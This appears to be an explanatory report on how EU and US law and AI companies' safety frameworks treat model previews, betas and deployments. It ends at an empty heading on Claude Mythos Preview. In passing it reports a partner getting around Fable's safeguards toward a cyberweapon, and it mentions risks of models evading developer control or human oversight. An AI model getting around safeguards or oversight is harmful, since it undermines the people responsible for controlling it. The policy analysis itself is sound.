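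The Commission's AI Office may now set up its own sandbox, which is the more relevant change for large AI developers. It would be open to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including most of the well-known chatbots. But the AI Office has no duty to create one, and small and medium-sized companies would have priority. A leading developer seems very unlikely to delay a worldwide preview to wait for a place.

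### Signs instead of approval: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from 11 December 2027. Article 4 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 4*, contains two exemptions for products that do not yet comply, both of which limit what national authorities can prohibit. Under Article 4(2), a member state may not prevent a company from presenting or using a non-compliant product, including a prototype, at a trade fair, exhibition or demonstration, provided that a visible sign states that the product does not comply and will not be available on the market until it does.

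Article 4(3) lets a company make unfinished software available for as long as testing requires, again with a visible sign. The sign must state that the software does not comply and will be available only for testing. Article 4(4) excludes safety components from this exemption. These are the parts of a product that other EU laws regulate because people's safety depends on them.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) name alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of unfinished software. They also state that manufacturers should assess the risks before release, meet the security requirements and deal with vulnerabilities as far as possible, and not force users to upgrade to a test version. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so these expectations are weaker than the article's own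 requirements for a sign and a time limit. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that does not represent the Commission's official position, repeats these points and sets no maximum period or number of testers.

A beta with a million users could therefore qualify if it were a real test. Article 4(3) does not mention price either, but a company that sold a beta for everyday work would struggle to argue that it was supplying the software only for testing.

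The exemption also has a different legal structure from the one in the AI Act, under which a proper test is not on the market. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the beta is on the market, but the authorities must tolerate its faults for a while. This is more accurate, since people outside the company are using the software, and it let lawmakers permit a widely used beta without denying that it is a product.

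How much these exemptions help an AI company depends on how it delivers its model. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products and any remote processing they need to work. It does not cover standalone online services, so a chatbot that people use only through a website probably falls outside the law and needs no exemption. If the same company offers a phone app that depends on its hosted model, the law covers both the app and the service behind it. The company could then use Article 4(3) for a beta of the app.

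Making the app free would not exempt it from the law, because supply can still be commercial if the company requires users to let it process their personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. A free beta that requires users to hand over personal conversations to train future models seems to fit that description.

### No matching clause in the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of either exemption. It does not mention trade fairs, and a sign reading "beta" or "does not comply" has no legal effect under the Act.

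The lack of an exemption for trade-fair displays causes few problems. Staff who operate a system on stage don't supply it to anyone, so they don't need an exemption. A visitor who types a question into a laptop on the company's stand uses the system but gets no right to keep using it. Under the Blue Guide, a product that a company displays or operates under controlled conditions at a fair is also not yet on the market. This probably covers the laptop if staff stay in control of it, but it would not cover a card with a login code that visitors take home.

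A demo could still cause trouble if the company used its CV tool on stage to rank real applicants for one of its own vacancies, because it would arguably be putting the system into service for its own use. The company could avoid this by using invented applicants.

The gap matters much more for betas. Suppose that in January 2028 the company releases its CV tool as a phone app, with a clear notice that this is a test version which does not yet meet EU requirements. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities would have to allow the beta for as long as the testing needed. Under the AI Act, the same app would be a high-risk system on the market, and by posting the notice the company would come close to admitting a breach. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The company could not rely on this, because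 in using Article 4(3) it has said that the beta does not meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

### Which conditions carry over to an online model

The exemptions share four conditions: people must know what they are dealing with, the arrangement must be temporary, its purpose must be limited, and ordinary supply must come later. The exemptions differ greatly in how strictly they apply these conditions.

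| Condition | AI Act test under Article 60 | Prototype at a fair | Unfinished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or notice | Individual information and documented consent | Visible sign | Visible sign |
| Time limit | Six months, with one extension of six | Length of the event | As long as testing requires |
| Purpose | Gathering data and checking conformity | Presentation or use at the event | Testing |
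| Limit on supply | Only the participants in the approved plan | None until the product complies | None except for testing |
| Prior approval | Required, though silence may count | Not required | Not required |

A time limit is easy to apply to an online model. The developer can announce a closing date and switch the preview off, which is simpler than collecting prototypes from customers. Like a recall, this works only while the developer hosts the model.

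Labels carry over less well to AI previews. A sign beside a prototype reaches everyone who sees the prototype. A notice in a chat app does much the same, but a notice in an API's documentation reaches only the programmers who read it, not the people who use what they build. AI labels are also less specific. Signs under the Cyber Resilience Act state that the product does not comply with the Act, while "preview" and "experimental" don't specify which checks the developer has yet to finish.

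Limiting the purpose is harder still. A company testing a CV tool knows what the tool is for, but people use a general model for whatever they like, and the developer often can't tell whether a user is trying it out or relying on it. Contracts can help in a limited preview. Google's preview of three OpenAI models was limited to development and internal testing, which is close to a test-only condition. But Anthropic's partners received Claude Mythos Preview partly to secure real software, so an exemption for testing would fit that arrangement badly.

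The limit on supply works at a trade fair because visitors leave without the prototype. An online preview cannot stay within that limit, because giving users access to the model is supplying it. The only close equivalent of a trade-fair display is therefore a demo that the company's own staff control.

Article 60's requirement that people can disregard or reverse the system's output is much easier to meet for a chatbot that only gives advice, at least while its users have time to check it, than for an agent. A preview user can ignore a bad email draft but can't take back an email the agent has already sent, and its recipient never agreed to take part in a test.

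## What American law counts as deploying or releasing a model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety report by the time they "deploy" a model. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. This exemption depends on the purpose of the access, whereas the EU's exemption for real-world tests depends on an approved plan.

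A limited preview is very probably a deployment in California if the partners use the model for their own work. The same will be true in New York from January 2027. A federal executive order of June 2026 also treats access for chosen partners as a release. Public betas are harder to classify because the developer may be selling a product and collecting feedback at the same time.

### The definition of "deploy"

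Under *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access to it for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The Act excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

This definition is broader than the EU's in some ways. It does not require commercial activity, and one outside user anywhere is enough. The Act does not define "preview", "beta" or "release", so using one of these labels does not by itself change whether a model has been deployed. Internal use is not deployment, because a company's own staff are not a third party, but the Act covers it separately. Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of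 catastrophic risks from internal use.

The table applies the definition to the main forms of early access.

| Form | Available to a third party? | Main purpose | Report due when access opens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo run by staff | No | Publicity | No |
| Outside testing under contract | Yes | Evaluating the model | No |
| Unnamed model on a comparison site | Yes | Probably evaluating the model | Probably not |
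| Limited preview for partners' own work | Yes | Use | Yes |
| Business trial for building and testing software | Yes | Usually developing the customer's product | Probably |
| Free public beta | Yes | Disputable | Probably |
| Paid public beta | Yes | Disputable, but payment suggests use | Very probably |

The business trial shows how narrow the exception is. A customer that builds its own software with a model is not developing the model, even though Google limits its preview of OpenAI's models to "development and internal testing," which resembles the wording of the exception. The customer may be evaluating the model to decide whether to buy it, but if that were enough, every free trial would be exempt.

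California law may treat codenamed models on Arena differently than European law does, because in California wanting feedback is a good defence. A developer that uses Arena's votes and conversations to choose between candidate models and improve them is doing roughly what the exception describes.

### Who decides the primary purpose

Suppose a developer charges $30 a month for a public beta, asks users to rate the answers and trains the next version on their conversations. The Act does not specify who decides whether the beta's main purpose is to earn income or to improve the model. In practice the developer decides first, by either publishing a report or opening the beta without one. The California Attorney General can disagree and sue, and a court would then decide.

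State agencies have little power to settle the meaning of "deploy" earlier. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers addressed opposition to the bill partly by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and a power for the Attorney General to adjust definitions by regulation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to that of "deploy".

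The exception could depend on the developer's purpose or on the third party's. Grammatically, the purpose belongs to the act of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts. But the main definition also describes access "for" something, and there it means what the third party will do with the model. If the exception is read the same way, it covers only outsiders who are helping to develop or evaluate the model. A million people who use a beta for homework and emails would not qualify, whatever the developer hoped to learn from them. This second reading fits the aim of the Act better, because those people are exposed to the model just as they would be after a full release.

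The word "primary" allows for mixed purposes, so charging a fee does not by itself make a test a deployment. For example, an evaluator could pay for computing time. Collecting feedback cannot be enough for the exemption, because developers also collect it from finished products, and no chatbot would then count as deployed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model partly on "production data", meaning data from products in use. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, describes public use of its Grok models on the social network X as a way to find and reduce risks faster.

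By mid-March 2026, xAI was offering a beta of Grok 4.20 through its API, in three variants that The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* described. The model card is dated 7 April, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the model as generally available from 14 April. If the model was above the Act's computing threshold and the card was xAI's first report on it, the card was late if the beta was a deployment, but on time if it was mainly a test.

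The beta looks more like a deployment because an API is meant to let customers combine a model with their own software, which is one of the uses in the definition. But the date on the card does not prove that xAI had published nothing earlier, and nobody appears to have complained about it.

A court would probably give more weight to a beta's terms than to its name. If the terms let customers build the model into finished products, and the developer advertises it for everyday work, the claim that the beta is mainly a test is weak. That claim is stronger if the developer has a written test plan, a closing date and a limited number of users. A developer that is unsure whether its beta counts as deployment can avoid the problem by publishing its report when the beta opens.

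### What the report must contain

The developer must publish the transparency report on its website before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. Every frontier developer, large or small, must include:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

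Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety frameworks. A system card that contains this information is enough. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

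These requirements are modest and don't include official approval or a waiting period, which weakens any argument that a report would be too burdensome for a preview. The report may appear at the same time as the model, so the first partners may have no time to read it before they start work.

The Act requires the report to give the model's release date but does not define "release", so a developer that opens a preview in June and plans general availability in September could arguably give either month. June is the better answer, because the duty to report arises at deployment and readers of the report need to know when outside use began.

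### What happens when the preview changes

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If a preview was a deployment, its report also covers an identical finished model, but a substantially changed one needs a new report. If the preview was exempt as a test, the first report is due at general availability, however long the test lasted.

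The Act leaves large developers much of the judgement about when a change is substantial enough to require a new report. Each must describe in its safety framework how it decides this. The developer must then comply with that framework, so a broader definition of a substantial change creates more legal duties. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

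Frequent small updates are a particular problem for previews. A developer might change a preview every week for three months, with no single change being substantial, and end up with a version very different from the one in the first report. The Act does not specify whether to compare a new version with the previous week's or with the one in the last report. Comparing it with the one in the last report would be more sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid a new report by dividing a large change into small ones.

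Google's update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, shows how much can depend on this judgement. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an investigation by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance".

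A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. Google later said it had run further safety tests. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports Google's position that the improvement did not trigger the requirements of its framework. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that people had therefore used that model for seven days while Google relied on its predecessor's evaluation.

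That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Gallagher presented the case as a possible breach of Google's framework, not of SB 53. If the inference is right, the update was a new model under SB 53, and Google's definition of a substantial change would not matter. If Deep Think was the old model with more time to reason, it is much less clear that anyone had modified the model. Outsiders can't tell from the product's name which was true.

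### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements applies whether or not a developer has deployed anything. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers must also not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban can cover a blog post, a video or a remark on stage about a model that nobody outside the company can use, because it is not limited to formal reports.

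"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company that exaggerates how well its preview writes code does not break this rule, although consumer or securities law may apply.

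The ban would cover a launch post that falsely claims a preview cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. It could also cover false claims that a model is dangerous, for example if a company invented a catastrophic risk to make a limited preview look more impressive. If a large developer announced that it had completed every test in its framework when half were unfinished, the statement would be false even if the model were harmless.

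The Act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that carefully tested a preview and reported the results honestly would be protected even if later research proved it wrong. Because a statement must meet both conditions, an executive who sincerely declared a model safe without asking whether anyone had tested it probably would not be protected.

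Only large developers face the Act's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Gallagher argues that such fines do little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The embarrassment of a public case may matter more to such companies than the fine.

### The complaints so far

No complaint or enforcement action over the timing of a report appears to be public as of early December 2026. The known accusations are about what OpenAI did or left out.

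The earliest dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards that its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

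The Midas Project made a further accusation in September, this time involving a preview. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to meet its legal duties, covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in a tier for each kind of risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, those assessments do not cover loss of control.

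The complaint is about content, but it also provides some evidence on classification. OpenAI published one system card for the limited preview and another for the July release, as a developer would if it regarded both as deployments. But OpenAI may only have been cautious, since publishing a card doesn't mean accepting that the law requires one.

California is still working out how to apply the Act. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) writes that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Ziosi expects early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, to shape the state's practice for years. What companies do and officials accept could also settle the meaning of "primary purpose" long before a court considers it.

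### New York's version

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as California does, with the same exception. It also copies the transparency report requirement, the rule on substantially modified versions and the ban on false statements. A developer that correctly classifies its preview under California law should therefore be able to classify it the same way in New York.

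New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The state also requires large developers to file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, so this duty applies whether or not a preview counts as a deployment. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry it out and contains a section on rulemaking, so New York may be able to clarify by regulation what "primary purpose" means. California would probably have to wait for a lawsuit or a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

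### The federal order on trusted partners

The main federal text on early access is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days.

Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer works with officials to choose those partners.

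The order therefore treats a limited preview as a release. If a company plans to admit 20 partners on 1 March and the public on 1 May, the government's review window could open on 30 January and would close on 1 March. The order does not provide for another review before the public launch.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that it is a mistake to describe the framework as giving officials access "before public release", as the law firm HSF Kramer and many others do. It also points out that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may have privileged access. A developer and the government could therefore restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

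The order is unclear about how the 30-day window applies when a company skips the limited preview and launches directly to the public, because the window comes before access for "other trusted partners" and such a launch has none. The sensible reading is that the window ends when anyone outside the government gets access.

A model usually counts as released under the federal order at the same point that it counts as deployed under SB 53. Officials who test a model are evaluating it, so their access is probably not a deployment in California. Partners who use the model to secure a bank's software are using it for their own work, so the developer must publish its report by the time they begin. The two laws could differ if government agencies start using the model to protect their own systems during the 30 days, because California could regard that access as a deployment even though it comes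 before release under the order.

The administration argues that models good at finding software flaws help both attackers and defenders, so defenders should have them first. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might benefit. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration sees a short voluntary review as a way to improve security without the burdensome regulation that the order criticises.

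### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models: Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted organisations. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

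The letter made no allowance for the limits on Mythos 5. Restricting access to a small group of approved partners may justify lighter safety rules, but it does not protect against an order based on nationality if any of the partners' staff are foreign.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations, under which revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. On this theory, a company can export a model by letting a foreign engineer in its office work with the weights, although California would not call that a deployment. The case for treating customers' remote use as an export is weaker, because the weights never leave the company's servers and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to online software. The House had passed a bill in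 January to extend the controls to remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

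According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. If so, taking part in an early review did not protect the company from a later ban. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. So for a few days the government made Mythos 5 a limited preview, open only to users it had authorised.

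### GPT-5.6 and the charge of unofficial licensing

While Anthropic's models were offline, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer reports that officials wanted time to evaluate security concerns. OpenAI released the model in June to the small group of government-approved partners described earlier, and more widely in July. A limited preview is usually a commercial choice or a developer's own precaution, but this one was also a response to a government request.

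OpenAI had not opposed government involvement in principle. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly endorsed the June executive order, according to Just Security. One of its executives told *Politico* that OpenAI wanted mandatory evaluations and added, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." That is an argument for formal rules, which the request over GPT-5.6 did not provide.

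Critics say the result amounts to licensing. HSF Kramer calls the review "not-so voluntary" because a developer that declines to take part risks sudden export controls. In October 2026, *Lawfare* published an analysis titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Just Security objects more to who benefits, arguing that large companies can help write the rules, become trusted partners and keep smaller competitors out.

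The charge is well supported in Anthropic's case, because the kind of letter Rozenshtein thinks the government used immediately imposes a licence requirement. It is harder to prove for OpenAI, because the executive order gave officials no power to block GPT-5.6 and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, and could reasonably have worried about refusing.

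Formal licensing would at least have given both companies published criteria and a decision they could challenge. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create a framework with proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions.

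The executive order's framework was due by 1 August. In November 2026 *The Information* reported that the administration would not disclose information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). So developers that have not dealt with officials directly can't know which models the framework covers or how the government chooses trusted partners. Customers who are not trusted partners have no published date by which a limited preview must end.

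## What AI companies' own policies count as deployment

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company's own rule about deployment can become a legal duty. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both cover limited previews, although Google's reviewers may let a small preview go ahead without the main safety assessment. Anthropic's current policy covers models it has deployed "publicly" or "internally", and a preview for a few partners doesn't clearly fit either word. All three companies also apply some of their rules to internal use.

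METR, a research non-profit, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September.

### What triggers testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

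OpenAI's examples include "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally, any update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and any significant change in the conditions of use, such as releasing the weights of an existing model. Opening a partner preview to everyone is not among the examples, but it should count if OpenAI had judged the model safe partly because it trusted the partners, since that reasoning would not apply to the general public.

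Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. The assessment estimates how close the model is to being able to contribute to severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A later version needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. So if Google assesses a model before a preview, it may release the finished version without a second assessment.

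Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, relies more on regular reporting. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. The original policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

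Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. But in most cases, whether a preview counts as deployment now affects what Anthropic must publish more than whether it may go ahead.

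| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers testing or analysis? | A plan to "deploy externally", a major new agent, or a significant change in the conditions of use | The regular reporting cycle, or a decision to "publicly deploy" a significantly more capable model | The "first external deployment" |
| Does a limited preview count? | Yes, but trust in the partners can serve as a safeguard | Unclear, because the policy does not define "publicly" | Yes, but reviewers may waive the assessment if the risk is low |
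| Does internal use count? | Yes for "significant agents" and for models at the Critical level | Yes, if the model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones | Only "high-risk internal deployment", and only for risks of misalignment and automated research |
| When does the company report? | For "major deployments" | At each release, plus a Risk Report every three to six months | It aims to inform authorities if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

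### How the frameworks treat partner previews

A footnote in Google's policy lets the company skip the assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as a preview for "a small number of trusted testers". Google's reviewers must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. This condition is sensible because it makes them assume the worst about a model they have not fully tested.

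However, Google does not define "small" or "trusted", and its own staff make the decision. Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An outside partner would have no way of knowing whether Google had used the waiver.

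OpenAI has no comparable waiver, but its policy has a similar effect. Its staff can argue that a model is safe because of "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore approve a preview for 20 hospitals and banks with weaker filters than a public chatbot would need.

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for trusted users. Its October 2024 policy required intensive attempts to break the safeguards of any system open to general access. It required only access controls and monitoring for systems limited to internal use, safety testing or "sufficiently trusted users". In plans that accompanied that version, Anthropic (2026) described vetting partners by their trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was.

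Anthropic's current policy leaves a gap. Suppose the company gives ten outside laboratories a model that is far better at biology than any before it. The model is not publicly deployed in the ordinary sense, and the policy's rule for internal models applies only if they pose greater risks of misalignment (acting against their developer's intentions) or of automating research. Read literally, the policy would not require Anthropic to publish an extra analysis of the biological risk until the public launch.

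This may never happen. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could decide that "publicly" covers everyone outside Anthropic. The officer also reviews major contracts, and the policy gives "deployment partnerships" as an example of these, which suggests that Anthropic regards partner access as some kind of deployment. State law would also require a report if the laboratories used the model for their own work.

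Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks treat partner previews differently. Meta's framework ties each level of risk to a decision: stop development, do not release, or release with suitable safeguards. At the middle level, only a core research team may have access, which appears to rule out a partner preview as well as a public launch. xAI's framework lists tiered availability as one of its safeguards, so trusted partners and government agencies might get functions that ordinary users don't.

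### Use inside the company

Google applies its rules on misuse only to external deployment. It reasons that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its own employees from misusing a model. Its rules on misalignment also cover high-risk internal deployment, because a model could act against its developer's wishes whoever is using it. So do its rules on models that speed up AI research.

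OpenAI makes a similar distinction for models with High cyber ability, requiring protection against misuse before external deployment and protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. Because the strictest rules already apply to these models, it makes little difference whether a preview counts as deployment.

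OpenAI first had to use the Critical rules in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might qualify as Critical because of its hacking ability. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every internal use of Astra with tools. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

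Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch and called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed". By then, the extra monitoring had been in place for almost four weeks.

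OpenAI has promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, because the risks of developing and testing models internally are growing. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, has a section on internal deployment, so the public can now learn something about how OpenAI used a model before launch.

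### When a report is due

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing test results for "major deployments" but does not define "major". When OpenAI introduced the framework, it promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for several earlier systems. The systems it listed included GPT-4.5 and Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, both of which it had launched as research previews. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that a research preview is not a release.

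The Frontier Governance Framework uses a third word, "launch", and has OpenAI publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". A limited preview for 20 partners is arguably a launch, but it may not be a major deployment.

Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model. Its Risk Reports follow a separate timetable, so they may not cover a new model for months. The company's policy fills part of this gap by requiring a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. If an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising those risks, which could be before a preview opens.

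### Earlier promises about "release"

Before these frameworks, companies had made voluntary promises to governments, and people later disputed what "release" meant in them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external security testing of their systems "before their release" and publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope covered only models more powerful than the best then available.

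The word "public" excludes a preview for selected partners. It does not clearly exclude an experimental model that anyone can use in a free app, though a company could argue that an experimental model has not yet been released. This disagreement arose in 2025, when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" before publishing a model card. The White House text also sets no deadline, so a company that reports late can say it still intends to keep its promise.

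The commitments were meant to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that SB 53 has replaced them, at least for publishing reports. That argument is weaker for other subjects in the commitments, such as research on bias.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies including xAI made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, refer to deployment instead. The companies agreed to assess risks "before deploying that model or system" and, as appropriate, before and during training. The text does not limit deployment to public deployment, so it can cover a partner preview. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but not to publish a report on every model. The Seoul text is therefore a better basis than the White House text for a complaint about missing tests, but a worse one for a complaint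 about a missing report.

The Seoul companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In an update for that summit, OpenAI (2025) said its rules allowed it to continue developing a model only if the model's risk, with safeguards in place, was "high" or below. OpenAI therefore already had a safety rule that applied before any release.

### What the labels mean for customers

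A label such as "preview" sets customers' expectations about price, support and stability. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini API had the clearest system of labels in 2025. Experimental models were typically unsuitable for production use (use in a finished product or service) and had tighter usage limits. Google did not promise that an experimental model would ever become stable. Developers could use preview models in production, usually for a fee, and would get at least two weeks' notice before Google withdrew them. Google recommended stable models for most finished apps.

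These terms could also matter under SB 53. A company that permits production use of a preview would have a weaker claim that the preview was mainly a test. Google's warning against using experimental models in production would support such a claim for those models.

Suppliers also limit their own responsibility for unfinished services. Google Cloud offers products "as is", possibly with limited support, until they become generally available. OpenAI's service terms have a similar clause for its alpha, beta, preview and early-access services. The clause removes OpenAI's promise to compensate customers for certain legal claims, and OpenAI does not guarantee that these services will ever become generally available. A business that relies on a preview therefore takes on risks that the supplier would share once the service was generally available.

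"Research preview" is the vaguest of these labels. OpenAI used it in November 2022 for ChatGPT, which was free to anyone, and in January 2025 for Operator, which was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Anthropic added "gated" to the label for Mythos Preview and admitted only selected organisations. The label shows that the company expects to learn from users, but not how many users there are, what they pay or whether they are doing research.

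Data use often depends more on payment than on whether a model is labelled "experimental" or "preview". Under the Gemini API's terms, Google could use prompts from its unpaid service to improve its products, but not prompts from the paid service. Google would therefore normally collect training data from users of a free experimental model, but not from users of a paid preview. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, even though the customers are vetted organisations.

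A preview label can also describe a way of accessing a model rather than the model itself. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model already powered the company's AI app and website when Meta announced a "private preview via API to select partners". Someone looking only at the API could have thought Muse Spark was still in limited testing, even though the public was using it.

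### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

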